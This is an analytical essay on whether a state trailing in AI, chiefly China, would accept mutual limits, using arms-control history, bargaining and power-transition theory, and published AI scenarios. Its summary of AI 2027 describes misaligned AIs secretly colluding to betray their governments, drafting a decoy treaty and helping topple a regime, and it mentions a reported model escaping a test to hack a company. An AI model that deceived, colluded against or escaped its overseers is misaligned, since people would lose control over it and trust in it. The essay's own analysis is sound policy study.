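# Is the State That Trails in AI More Willing to Accept Mutual Limits?

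## What it means to trail, and what kinds of limit a state can be offered

In arms control agreements, states restrict the weapons they develop, build or use. The best-known examples cover warships and nuclear missiles. Researchers now propose similar agreements for artificial intelligence (AI), mostly between the United States and China, and much of the discussion depends on the fact that China is behind. Does being behind make a state more willing to accept limits that bind both sides?

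It is about equally easy to argue that a trailing state is more willing to accept mutual limits and that it is less willing. A state that is losing a race has reason to want the race stopped, and a limit on both sides holds back the stronger one. But a limit signed today tends to fix today's positions, so a state that expects to catch up should refuse until it has done so. Testing either argument requires more precise definitions of "trailing" and "limit", because a state can trail by one measure and lead by another, and some limits hold a gap in place while others let the weaker side close it.

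### Behind in what?

States' positions in AI are usually compared by their compute and their frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI. In training, software uses enormous quantities of text and other data to adjust the numbers inside a model until its output improves. The United States leads China in both compute and frontier models. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) see that lead as one reason China favours AI arms control.

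A state may trail by different amounts in compute and in model capability. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) points out that models would keep improving under a cap on training compute, because developers would still find better data and algorithms. A state with few chips but clever engineers could therefore be far behind in the compute a treaty counts, yet fairly close in the capabilities people worry about.

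Missile negotiators also had trouble telling which state trailed. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Interim Agreement, a product of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), which stopped both from starting new launch sites for land-based intercontinental missiles. The United States then had 1,054 such launchers and none under construction. The Soviet Union had an estimated 1,618, including those it was still building, according to the Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement* (2021), which reproduces the text with a commentary. By that count the United States trailed, but the count left out heavy bombers and the number of warheads each missile carried. So "trailing state" only has a clear meaning relative to a particular deal. It is the state with the weaker capability in the field that the deal would limit, and the leading state is the one with the stronger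 capability.

### Talks, conduct rules and capability limits

When people ask whether China "wants a deal", they may mean that it wants to talk, that it would accept rules on how to use AI, or that it would accept a cap on how much AI capability it can build. A government can be willing to make one of these commitments and still be far from willing to make the next.

Talks are the least demanding kind of limit, because a government can attend them without giving up any chips. In September 2026, during Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States, the two governments agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI-related incidents, according to *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from China's state news agency, Xinhua. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House called it the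 "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November.

Talks are weak evidence of willingness to accept limits. States use arms control to seek an advantage over each other as well as to cooperate, although *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) notes that commentators often treat the mere existence of negotiations as a sign of growing cooperation. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* describes a related tension, which goes back to the strategist Thomas Schelling: each party wants both the shared benefits of a deal and the best terms for itself. Public endorsements are not much more informative. China, Russia and the United States all voice support for nuclear arms control but disagree profoundly about its purposes and preconditions, as Acton, McDonald and Vaddi observe. Even a trailing state with no intention of signing a cap may have extra reasons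 to talk, since it could learn something about the leader's plans and perhaps slow them down.

Conduct rules are more demanding, since they restrict how a state uses a capability, though not the size of that capability. Joe Biden and Xi affirmed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Two years later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Donald Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither statement limits how many data centres a government can build.

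A capability limit restricts what a state may build, train or test. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) make the same distinction between arms treaties that cap the quantity of weapons states hold in peacetime and those that regulate only their use in war. Most of the disagreement over trailing states concerns capability limits, and a record of friendly summits and conduct rules is weak evidence of whether a trailing state would accept one.

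### Four kinds of limit

Suppose the leading state has 100 units of some capability, such as missiles or large data centres, and the trailing state has 25. The leader is ahead by 75 units, or by a ratio of 4 to 1.

| Limit | Leading state | Trailing state | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | stays at 100 | stays at 25 | stays at 75 |
| Equal ceiling of 100 | stays at 100 | may build up to 100 | can shrink to 0 |
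| Fixed ratio of 5 to 3, leader at 100 | stays at 100 | may build up to 60 | can shrink to 40 |
| Conduct rule | may keep building | may keep building | can grow or shrink |

A freeze holds both states at their current levels. Whether that is good for the trailing state depends on what would have happened without it. If the leader would have reached 400 units and the trailing state only 50, the freeze prevents a gap of 350. If the trailing state would soon have reached 100 while the leader slowed down at 120, the freeze prevents it from nearly catching up. A sensible government would accept the freeze under the first forecast and reject it under the second, even though the treaty and the gap at signing are the same in both cases.

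The details of a freeze can also matter a lot. The Interim Agreement let both sides finish launchers already under construction, which helped only the Soviet Union because the United States was not building any. If the trailing state in the example has 15 half-built units, the same clause would let it go from 25 to 40. The agreement also allowed both sides to modernise their missiles, so it limited the number of launchers much more firmly than their quality.

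An equal ceiling sets the same maximum for both states. In November 1974, at Vladivostok, Gerald Ford and Leonid Brezhnev agreed on one for a future treaty. The U.S. State Department's *Aide-Mémoire* on their meeting allows each side up to 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers in any mix, subject to some further restrictions. For a trailing state, the height of the ceiling matters as much as its equality. With a ceiling of 60, the leader in the example has to scrap 40 units. With a ceiling of 200, neither state has to scrap anything, and if the leader reaches 200 while the trailing state reaches only 50, the gap doubles to 150 even though both face the same limit.

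A trailing state may also be unable to build as much as a limit allows. If it cannot make or buy enough chips, perhaps because the leader refuses to sell them, it gets little from the right to own 100 units, and an equal ceiling of 100 affects it much like a freeze.

Finke's proposed AI agreement sets an equal ceiling on the compute used to train any one AI, which the signatories raise as certain conditions are met. It does not limit a state's total stock of chips. With a cap of 20 units per training run, the leader in the example could carry out five full-sized runs at once and the trailing state only one. Their best models might end up closer in capability, while the leader kept its advantage in how many experiments it could try and how many copies of a model it could run.

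A fixed ratio gives each side a stated share. The standard case is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, whose text appears in the UK Foreign Office's *Treaty Between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924). It allowed the United States and the British Empire 525,000 tons each of replacement capital ships (the largest warships), and Japan 315,000 tons, a ratio of 5 to 3. That ratio would be generous to the trailing state in the example, letting it more than double its holdings, from 25 to 60. But the state would also have to agree not to draw level while the treaty lasts. Which matters more to its government presumably depends on whether it compares the offer with what it has or with what it thinks it could get. A ratio of 4 to 1 would only make the existing gap binding.

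Conduct rules don't directly change the gap, but they can still favour one side. If only the leader is capable of some military use of AI, a ban on that use restricts the leader now and doesn't affect the trailing state until it gains the same ability. That should make such rules attractive to the weaker party, though it may also find them harder to enforce. Scharre and Lamberth argue that fear of enemy reprisal is what restrains armies in the heat of war, and a state that cannot retaliate in kind can threaten less.

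Real treaties mix these types. The Washington treaty of 1922 fixed a ratio for total tonnage, set an equal ceiling on each capital ship (35,000 tons, with guns of no more than 16 inches), and froze fortifications and naval bases in listed Pacific territories. Japan therefore accepted a smaller share of the ships as part of a package that also stopped its rivals from strengthening some of their bases in the region.

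### Five questions for every case

Comparing cases from different decades, and about very different weapons, only works if each one gets the same questions:

1. How large was the gap? A state with three-fifths of its rival's strength is in a different position from a state with a twentieth.
2. Was the gap closing? This stands in for what the trailing state could expect without a deal. Where possible the answer should rest on what its government believed at the time, since that is what it acted on.
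3. What kind of limit was on offer?
4. Who proposed it? Leaders have an obvious reason to propose freezes, and trailing states to propose equal ceilings or bans. A trailing state that asks for a limit of its own design has shown less than one that accepts the leader's.
5. What happened? The possible answers include refusal, a counter-offer, signature, and signature followed by cheating or withdrawal. Scharre and Lamberth count an agreement as successful only if it actually restrains behaviour, and they note that some agreements do so only for a time.

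### Counting the refusals

Studying only the treaties that states signed, though the natural approach, can give badly wrong answers about when states accept limits, because it leaves out every offer that somebody turned down. The signed treaties are also unusual events. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call arms control "exceedingly rare" in history, and Scharre and Lamberth likewise call it the exception.

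A hypothetical example shows how counting only signed treaties can mislead. Suppose a historian finds ten treaties in which one side was far behind and five between rough equals. The list suggests that trailing states are more willing to accept limits. The historian then finds records of 90 more offers that trailing states refused and five that equals refused. Trailing states accepted one offer in ten and equals accepted one in two, so trailing states were less likely to accept an offer even though they signed more treaties.

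The Cold War provides a real pair of this kind. Negotiations over a freeze failed in 1964, and similar talks succeeded in SALT I. The 1972 text alone shows that Moscow was willing to accept a freeze, but the earlier failure raises the question of what changed. Coe and Vaynman credit satellites, which by 1972 let each side count the other's missiles without sending inspectors. The launcher figures for 1972 are also consistent with a different explanation, that the Soviet Union had caught up. Two cases are too few to distinguish between these explanations, so more would be useful.

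Their work also suggests that a state may refuse a limit it would otherwise like because inspections would reveal its weakness. Between the world wars, the great powers managed to limit large warships, which spies and newspapers could count, but failed to limit armies and air forces, where checking compliance would have required inspections. Britain resisted those inspections partly because they would have exposed how low its military stocks had fallen. A record of the refusal alone would not distinguish such a state from one holding out for parity.

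Even a complete record of refusals would have gaps, because states don't make some offers that they expect the other side to refuse. They also make some offers only because they expect a refusal and want the other side to take the blame.

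## Who assumes that a trailing China would want a deal, and why

The idea that a China short of compute would want a deal appears in forecasts, in proposals for a pause on AI development and in arguments against any pause. Most writers give it a sentence or two. Some conclude that a deal is achievable. Others want the United States to extend its lead before setting the terms, and still others think Washington should refuse to negotiate.

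The fullest treatment is a scenario in which China's leaders have several alternatives to a deal and try most of them first.

### What China's leaders do in AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes, month by month, a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in every field. The race is between two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China. Kokotajlo and his colleagues wrote the scenario by repeatedly asking what would happen next. Their organisation, the AI Futures Project, is a small nonprofit, but the scenario reached a large audience, including Vice President JD Vance, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

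In mid-2026, China has about 12% of the world's AI compute, and DeepCent is about six months behind. The country's leader responds by pooling researchers and chips in one national effort. Party members discuss a blockade or invasion of Taiwan, where the best chips are made, and the intelligence agencies plan to steal OpenBrain's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Nobody in Beijing mentions arms control at this stage. In February 2027 China steals a model.

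By August DeepCent is only two months behind, but China's prospects are worse. Its AIs speed up its research tenfold while OpenBrain's give a 25-fold boost, and tighter American export controls make the gap more likely to grow than to shrink. The doves in Beijing propose another theft, and the hawks want to act against Taiwan. Only now does a treaty come up. Because China fears losing, the authors write, it has "a natural interest in an arms control treaty", but American diplomats ignore its overtures. That sentence is most of the argument. (The trailing American companies behave in much the same way. In July, when they see that they can't compete, they lobby for rules to slow OpenBrain.)

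China becomes interested in a treaty after the gap has fallen from six months to two, because it no longer expects to catch up. Research now moves so fast that a two-month gap matters more than a six-month gap did before.

After researchers find signs that OpenBrain's newest model is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend, the story splits into two endings. In the "Race" ending, OpenBrain carries on. By November China is desperate for a mutual slowdown, and its leader offers unprecedented concessions. He understands that the United States could use advanced AI to bring down his government, and Chinese safety researchers have also frightened him with their own case for misalignment. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why he should stop while he is winning, and he does not stop. Because the Chinese leader develops both fears at about the same time, it is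 hard to say, even within the story, how much of his offer comes from being behind.

In the "Slowdown" ending, OpenBrain shuts the suspect model down and rebuilds, which costs it the lead. In December 2027 its AI is about as capable as DeepCent's, but Washington has handed OpenBrain most of its American rivals' compute, giving it five times as much as DeepCent. China wants a mutual slowdown and considers going to war if it can't get one. The motive is again the gap it expects. Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint research project and an international regulator, but none of these happens. Neither government wants to be seen giving in, and neither is convinced that the technical checks would expose cheating. A few weeks later the President's AI adviser gives him a list of options that includes a compromise, but he chooses to race for outright victory.

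China's leaders spend seven months failing to get the slowdown they want, then agree to a treaty in July 2028. This is poor support for the idea that a trailing China would agree to one, because the treaty is a decoy. China's AI, which is misaligned, secretly offers to betray its own government to its American counterpart. The two AIs divide up the resources of space and draft the treaty, which both governments accept partly because their AIs recommend it. In 2030 the AIs, aided by the treaty, help to overthrow the Chinese Communist Party.

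### When the gap is expected to close

Many readers objected that the scenario underrates China. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* responds mainly by pointing to America's compute lead, but it concedes that China would be in a strong position if the decisive advances came in the 2030s, because by then China might be making large numbers of its own chips. The authors expect America's lead to shrink to almost nothing by 2030 if export controls are weak, but they think it could last until 2035 or beyond if controls are strict.

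This makes the assumption depend heavily on AI timelines. A Chinese leader who expects superintelligence in 2028 can see that domestic chips will come too late. One who expects it in 2036, or doesn't expect it at all, can decide from the same figures to wait. American forecasters who expect short timelines may be right about the technology but wrong about China's willingness to make a deal if Beijing doesn't share their forecast.

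In a later scenario from the same group, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), the United States briefly trails China. American officials find that their best model is probably misaligned, and they seriously consider a bilateral pause for the first time while they still believe they are ahead. Then they learn that China has overtaken them, thanks to a theft they haven't detected. They respond by merging the leading American companies and racing to regain the lead.

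So the Americans don't seek a deal when they are behind. The simplest explanation is that they have far more compute than anyone else and can expect to recover. A treaty follows in December 2027, once they have narrowly retaken the lead. By then Iran has attacked an American company's data centre, and Russia and China have threatened a nuclear response if American AI progress continues. The trailing states in this scenario do want limits, and they use threats to pursue them. As in *AI 2027*, AIs negotiate the important terms.

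The scenario writers best known for depicting a trailing China that wants a treaty have a more conditional view than that summary suggests. In their stories, a state wants limits when it expects to lose, and it may try theft or coercion before or alongside diplomacy. These stories are not evidence of how real governments behave.

### Weakness as a reason to expect agreement

Supporters of a mutual pause often use the shorter version of the argument. In March 2026 Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, published *Every Debate On Pausing AI* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. It is a dialogue between a supporter and an opponent of a pause. The supporter argues that the Chinese are "losing the race, so their incentive to pause is stronger than ours", and also mentions promising low-level discussions with Chinese scientists and Xi's expressions of concern about AI risk. The supporter admits that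 it isn't obvious China would agree, and suggests making the offer and preparing a framework that both governments could use after some alarming incident.

China could have a stronger incentive than the United States to accept a pause, as the supporter claims, and still prefer to keep racing. The pause he describes would slow the training of new models in both countries, under monitoring, and leave existing models running. He mentions no provision for China to catch up, so the Americans would presumably keep the better models. The pause would improve China's position in the race only if China would otherwise have fallen further behind.

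Four months later, Alexander made a similar argument for a rather different deal. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends, but does not predict, "Plan A", under which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that the exercise allows only America to be unusually wise. Other countries must behave as they naturally would, and may try to thwart America when that suits them. China's consent is therefore meant as a realistic forecast, although the plan as a whole is idealised. Alexander expects China to agree because it shares American worries about social disruption and existential risk, and because it is losing, so "an enforced tie would be in their favor".

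A tie in AI capabilities is a much better offer to China than a pause. Under Plan A, both countries raise a ceiling on AI capabilities at the same rate, and developers publish how they train their models, so China learns American training methods. In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, recorded in July 2026, Kokotajlo called this a serious concession to China and part of why China might accept. In return, the deal locks in some of America's advantage in compute. In the previous section's terms, Plan A combines an equal ceiling on capability with something like a fixed ratio for compute.

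The concession is valuable to China because a trailing state has more to learn from American training methods than a state at parity would. But because Plan A offers the weaker side something in return for joining, it doesn't test whether a state would agree just because it is behind.

Kokotajlo is also more cautious than Alexander about what Beijing wants now. He told 80,000 Hours that Chinese leaders probably don't take loss of control very seriously and probably think time is on their side. He expects them to turn down a deal as long as they believe both things. He thinks this could change if they come to fear loss of control, perhaps after more incidents like the one earlier in 2026 in which an OpenAI model broke out of a test and hacked another company. It could also change if they realise that America's compute will keep it ahead and that superintelligence is only a few years away.

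Alexander and Kokotajlo could both be right if Alexander is describing China's position and Kokotajlo is describing what its leaders believe about it. The leaders' beliefs matter more for predicting whether China would sign. Unless they agree that they are losing and don't expect to recover, the claim that China is losing doesn't support a prediction that it would be willing to sign.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* quotes an episode from the scenario in which China is the reluctant party. A training practice alarms American regulators, but their Chinese counterparts think it is fine. The President calls Xi, they threaten and shout at each other, and Xi eventually agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too. The critique objects that the supposed deal the two countries originally signed is solely a transparency mechanism. If so, Xi's consent to it tells us little about which limits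 he would accept later, when the two sides have to bargain over each one.

A second critic, Friedman, objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that a plan doesn't stress-test a policy if it assumes the political transformation that the policy needs. *AI 2040* doesn't claim that the transformation is likely. Its authors put the chance of something like Plan A at 5 to 20%, according to 80,000 Hours, while Friedman gives their individual estimates as 3 to 15%. Those odds depend on American as well as Chinese willingness, so they aren't an estimate of how China would respond to an offer.

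### A lead large enough to set the terms

Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* also envisions a deal, but for different reasons. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to give its owner a decisive military advantage, perhaps even the ability to disable a rival's nuclear forces. He argues that this would make any arms control agreement extremely unstable in a close race. A lead of a few months could decide the outcome, so each side would be tempted to resume development in secret and would fear that the other already had.

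He contrasts this with the nuclear reductions of the 1980s. The superpowers kept thousands of warheads each, so a side that cheated by building some more could not have overwhelmed the other. If both had gone down to zero, a small secret programme could have been decisive. He thinks AI limits during a period of rapid progress would resemble the case of zero warheads.

His answer is to build a lead of perhaps two years and offer China a deal once it is clear that the United States will win. China's leaders will then know they have lost, and "their only option is to come to the table". The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In exchange, it would get safety norms and a nonproliferation regime to stop the technology from spreading.

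This is hardly a mutual limit in the sense used here, because the leader finishes the race and then restricts who else may follow. Aschenbrenner cites the nuclear precedent, in which the United States offered help with civilian nuclear technology in return for nonproliferation. But that bargain restrained countries without nuclear weapons, while the Soviet Union, America's rival, kept its arsenal. China's willingness to accept American terms after defeat would also be very weak evidence that it would accept a cap on both sides while the race was still on.

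The claim that China would have no other option is also hard to reconcile with the rest of his argument. He would offer a deal partly to avoid last-ditch military attempts to sabotage the Western effort, and he expects tremendous incentives for first strikes while there is still time for them. A state that can attack data centres has at least one alternative to signing. It may also doubt a promise of noninterference from a country that will soon be too strong for anyone to enforce the promise.

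In *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028*, published in May 2026, the American AI company Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI, and links that lead to shaping the rules and norms that govern the technology. It describes a substantial democratic advantage in compute, with Chinese models not far behind in intelligence, and urges the United States not to make it easier for China to catch up. The ability to shape rules is a kind of bargaining power, but a large lead does not settle whether China would accept those rules.

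Widening the lead can also make a deal harder to reach. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that American chip export controls have probably made cooperation less likely. He gives more weight to smuggling than to the reason some people offer, that the controls soured Beijing on AI deals. If chips enter China illegally, the Chinese government may not know where they all are. Export controls might therefore make China keener on a deal but less able to prove that it has no hidden data centres.

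### The same premise as a reason to refuse

Dodge and Hochberg, who oppose AI arms control altogether, agree with the pause supporters that China favours limits partly because it is behind. But they expect China to use those limits to slow the leader while it catches up, so they see its interest as a reason not to make an offer, whereas the dialogue's supporter sees it as a reason to make one.

The two sides differ over whether a deal that helps China must hurt the United States. Dodge and Hochberg's conclusion follows easily if AI is mainly a contest for power, since anything that improves China's relative position then hurts the United States. Supporters of a pause think both countries face a serious risk of losing control of the technology. If they are right, a deal can help China and still be good for the United States.

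They may also have different deals in mind. A verified freeze would keep China behind in whatever it covered, unless China cheated. Plan A's equal ceiling would let China catch up while obeying every rule. Catching up is an explicit aim of the plan, because its authors fear a world in which one company or country is far ahead. Dodge and Hochberg's description of what China would get is therefore fairly accurate for Plan A but much less accurate for a well-enforced freeze.

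Much of China's AI progress may depend on American progress. Kokotajlo thinks so, and now favours regulating American companies first and then inviting China to match the rules, according to 80,000 Hours. If he is right, China would also slow down if the United States slowed or stopped, though the gap might still narrow.

Both camps predict that a trailing China will be interested in limits, so evidence of such interest can't show which camp is right. It would be more useful to know which limits China proposes, whether it would accept a freeze that left it behind, and how it behaves after signing. Both camps are wrong about China if its leaders would rather wait until they have caught up.

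### What players do in simulation games

Simulation games, in which players make decisions as governments and companies in an unfolding scenario, offer another kind of evidence. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours in July 2026 that his group had run about 100 of them, and that in a sizeable minority the United States and China agreed to a drastic joint shutdown of AI development. The shutdown usually came too late, for example after a superintelligent AI had gone rogue.

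He reasonably concludes that options that look absurd now can become available quickly in a crisis. He compares this to the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union, which was unthinkable until Hitler invaded the Soviet Union. In both cases, though, a common enemy brings the rivals together. A shutdown after an AI takeover attempt is evidence about fear of losing control, and it would make sense for both players whichever was behind. We can't tell from the overall count whether the China player was more willing to accept limits before the disaster.

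Role-play is good for exposing moves that a lone author would miss and for showing how one decision leads to another, but it is a poor way to estimate how often something would happen. The players aren't China's leaders and lose nothing if they misjudge the situation. The organisers also decide how much compute each side starts with and how dangerous the AIs are, which could easily determine whether a deal looks attractive. A hundred games built on similar assumptions therefore provide much less evidence than a hundred independent observations.

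The evidence is also somewhat circular, because the same group runs the games and publishes the scenarios. Kokotajlo thought the sudden treaty in AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario came a bit too fast and was a bit too optimistic, but he took it seriously because similar things often happen in the group's games. That shows the scenario is consistent with how people play the game. It would be more informative to run the same game many times, with China's chip production catching up in half the runs and stagnating in the other half, and record who proposes which limit before anything goes wrong.

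## What bargaining theory and power-transition theory predict for the weaker side

In bargaining theory, a party's outside option is what it expects to get without an agreement. For a state in an AI race, that is what it expects from continuing to race, minus the cost of racing. The state should accept a limit that gives it more than this. China's outside option is better if its chip production is catching up than if it is stagnating.

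Suppose the trailing state has 25% of the two rivals' combined capability, and the leader offers a freeze that would keep it at that share. Suppose also that the trailing government considers the expense of racing as bad as losing 10 percentage points of combined capability.

| Share the trailing state expects from racing | Value after costs | Response to a freeze at 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30 | refuses |
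| 35% | 25 | is indifferent |
| 25% | 15 | accepts |
| 20% | 10 | accepts |

In the third row, the state expects to hold its position but accepts the freeze, which lets it keep that position without racing. It would even give up a gain of less than 10 points to avoid the race.

Whether a trailing state should accept a freeze depends on how it expects its share of capability to change, not on the size of today's gap. Suppose that continuing to race lowers a state's payoff by 10 points. A state with only 5% of capability that expects to reach 20% should refuse a freeze, because racing yields 10 and freezing yields 5. A state with 45% is much closer to parity, but if it expects to slip to 40%, it should accept a freeze, because freezing yields 45 and racing yields 30.

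Governments don't know how a race will end. If the trailing state thinks it will finish with either 40% or 20%, it should refuse the freeze only if it puts the chance of the better result above 75%. An optimistic government can therefore refuse a deal that a slightly less optimistic one would sign. This calculation leaves out the chance that the race ends in disaster for everyone, which is central to many formal models of AI races.

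A trailing state that refuses a freeze may still accept other limits. In the first row, the leader would end up with 60%, or a net 50% if it loses the same 10 points to racing as the trailing state does. The trailing state's net 30% and the leader's 50% add up to 80%, so racing wastes 20 points that a deal could save. Any agreement that gives the trailing state between 30% and 50% is better for both than the race. That range excludes a freeze at 25% but includes a fixed ratio of 35 to 65, so a rising state that refuses a freeze and asks for 35% may simply be bargaining.

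### What a smaller share can still do

Percentage points are a crude measure of what a government cares about. In *Realists as Optimists* (1994), the political scientist Charles Glaser argues that a state concerned with its security should focus more on which military missions it could carry out, such as defending its territory or retaliating after an attack, than on whether it has more weapons than its rival. If 25% is enough to deter an attack, the state loses little by staying there, but if it isn't, a freeze may be dangerous even if the state gives up little by agreeing to it.

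Glaser compares the risks of racing with the risks of arms control. A state that races may lose, and even if it wins, it can end up less safe because a frightened rival may become more dangerous. If the state accepts arms control, its rival may cheat and gain a lead. Arms control is the better choice when racing is riskier, which is more likely if the state doubts that it can win and could detect cheating early enough to respond.

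A trailing state is less likely to win the race, which favours a deal. But it may also be more vulnerable if the leader cheats, since a leader with three times as many factories can presumably build more in the months before anyone notices. Glaser's account therefore doesn't imply that weaker states are generally keener on arms control, but it does explain why a far weaker state might be content with a small force, or refuse to freeze one that is too small to do its job.

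### Challengers that expect to overtake

Power-transition theory, which A. F. K. Organski introduced in his 1958 book *World Politics*, concerns war between a dominant state and a rising one. It suggests a reason for the rising state to refuse limits. Organski pictured international politics as a pyramid, with the dominant nation at the top and the other great powers just below. In his account, the dominant nation and its supporters divided the benefits of the international order before some of their rivals had grown strong, and they seldom grant the newcomers much.

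In power-transition theory, the danger of war comes from a state that is powerful, dissatisfied and still growing. Organski and Kugler (1981), in *The War Ledger*, argue that war is most likely when great powers are near parity, and that the weaker side is more likely to start it. The older balance-of-power theory held instead that equality keeps the peace and that the stronger side is the likely aggressor. The challenger rises mainly through its own development, as its economy grows and its government gets better at mobilising resources, so the leader can't easily stop it by rearranging alliances.

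To test this, they compared pairs of states contending for leadership from 1860 onwards. They measured power by national output and counted two states as roughly equal if the weaker had at least 80% of the stronger's output. They found no major wars in the four cases where the contenders were unequal, or in the six where the contenders were roughly equal but neither was overtaking the other. Five of the ten cases in which one state was overtaking the other ended in war.

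The test includes cases that did not lead to war, whereas most earlier studies, as Lake and Wan (2025) observe, examined only wars. But it covers only twenty cases, and the same great powers recur in them. Half of the overtakings passed without a major war, so the result is better evidence that overtaking raises the risk of war than that it determines whether war occurs.

The most useful part of power-transition theory for arms control is its description of the challenger. Organski's dissatisfied states expect to rival or surpass the leader, and they won't accept a subordinate position when dominance would bring them much more. Such a state should reject a freeze, and probably any ratio that keeps it permanently second. The theory doesn't clearly explain why the challenger would start a war, since a state that will be stronger in ten years could wait. This gap matters less for arms control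 than for explaining wars, because a challenger has reason to reject a freeze whether it plans to wait or to fight.

A challenger whose growth has stalled can no longer expect its position to improve by waiting. If it has stalled far below the leader, power-transition theory predicts peace, but the two states could remain at peace without a treaty and keep arming. The stalled state's reason to sign is to save some of the cost of arming. A challenger that has stalled just short of parity might gamble on war while it still has a chance, though the six peaceful cases of equality without overtaking are mild evidence against this.

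Power-transition theory also concerns national power as a whole, while a limit on AI concerns one capability. China could trail badly in compute and still be a rising power by Organski's measure. Its leaders might then see an AI freeze as a small concession in a contest they expect to win, or as an attempt to stop their rise in the field that matters most, and the theory doesn't predict which.

### Objections to the theory

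Lebow and Valentino's *Lost in transition* (2009) finds little support for the main empirical implications of power-transition theory. They argue that no state has been strong enough for any long period to order the international system to suit itself at the expense of the other major powers, which would mean there was hardly ever a dominant state to overtake. They also find that power transitions are remarkably rare.

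A defender could reply that the theory requires only that the strongest state benefit more from the existing order than its rivals do, and Organski's pyramid does place other very powerful nations just below the top. This answers the first objection but not the second. If transitions are rare, we have few cases that show how rising states behave in them.

Other critics dispute the rising state's motives. Washington Monthly (2016) cites Richard Ned Lebow's finding that the rising states of Sweden, Prussia, Russia, Japan and the United States were eager to join the great powers and reluctant to attack the leading ones. Established powers usually tried to integrate them. *The Past and Future of War* describes rising powers as particularly aggressive because they want recognition. The two claims are compatible if rising states prove themselves mainly by fighting states other than the leader.

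Power-transition theorists can answer that their theory doesn't predict that satisfied rising states will fight. That answer is fair only if we can tell which states are dissatisfied before a war starts. Otherwise any rising state that stays peaceful can be called satisfied afterwards, and the theory becomes very hard to refute.

If Lebow is right about status, a rising state might care about the form of a limit as well as the capability it allows. An equal ceiling gives the trailing state the formal status of a peer, even if it can't build up to the ceiling for years, whereas a ratio formally ranks it second. A government that wants recognition could accept an equal ceiling and reject a ratio even when both permit the same forces in practice.

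A trailing state might also accept a limit early on for tactical reasons. Duan notes in *Power transition in process* that a rising power may accommodate the dominant one to reduce early hostility. Such a state would sign because it expects to overtake its rival and wants to be left alone until then. We could infer little from its signature about how it would behave near parity.

### Leaders that expect to be overtaken

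Robert Gilpin and Dale Copeland see more of the danger in the declining leader. Like Organski, Gilpin traced major wars to uneven growth, which leaves the distribution of power out of line with the existing order, as P2P Foundation's *Power Transition School of Hegemonic Studies* summarises. But in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981) he treated preventive war, an attack to stop a rival from becoming stronger, as an attractive option for a declining leader. Copeland goes further in *The Origins of Major War* (2000), arguing that dominant military powers tend to start major wars when they expect a deep and unavoidable decline, since their chances of winning will only get worse.

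The First World War can be made to fit either theory of who is tempted to attack, depending on which rival we compare Germany with. In power-transition accounts, Germany is the challenger to Britain. Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), emphasises that German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power, which made Germany the declining side.

Racing is worth less to a trailing state if the leader might attack to stop its rise. The state in the earlier example, which expects 40% and refuses a freeze, would do better to accept the freeze if there were more than a one-in-eight chance that the leader would attack before it got there and leave it with nothing. A rising state can therefore accept a limit even when it has no doubt about its own growth, because it fears how the leader will respond to that growth.

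The cost of an arms race can push the leading state towards war as well as towards arms control. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, quotes a letter that President Dwight Eisenhower wrote in 1953, before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force. Eisenhower thought the United States could deter an attack, but worried that paying for deterrence indefinitely "would either drive us to war" or lead to some form of dictatorship. A mutual limit would have been another way to escape the expense, if both sides could have relied on it.

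If the leader proposes a freeze, the trailing state may take the offer as a sign that the leader expects to lose ground, and become more confident about waiting. This inference isn't always sound, because a leader may also want a freeze to save money or out of fear of the technology.

### Promises that a stronger state would break

There is nearly always some division that both sides prefer to a costly fight, yet they sometimes fail to agree on one. One of Fearon's explanations is the commitment problem, in which a state can't bind itself to keep a promise once it has become strong enough to demand more. In his model, the two states already understand each other's strength and motives perfectly, so better information would not help.

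Suppose a rising state would have a 25% chance of defeating its rival in a war today and a 60% chance in a few years. War would destroy a fifth of what they are fighting over, and the winner would take the rest.

1. If the leader attacks now, it wins with a probability of 75% and can expect 60% of the original value (three-quarters of the remaining 80%).
2. A permanent peace that gave the leader 70% and the rising state 30% would be better for both, since the rising state can expect only 20% from fighting now.
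3. Once the rising state is stronger, it can expect 48% from fighting. It will no longer settle for 30%, whatever it promised.
4. The leader can then keep at most 52%, which is less than the 60% it expects from attacking today.
5. The leader foresees this and attacks, although both sides would have preferred the 70–30 peace.

Even if the rising state tries to buy the leader off by giving up everything for the first year, one good year doesn't compensate a patient leader for all the worse years that follow. As Fearon points out, the leader fears the peace it will have to accept after its rival has grown stronger, even if it expects no later attack.

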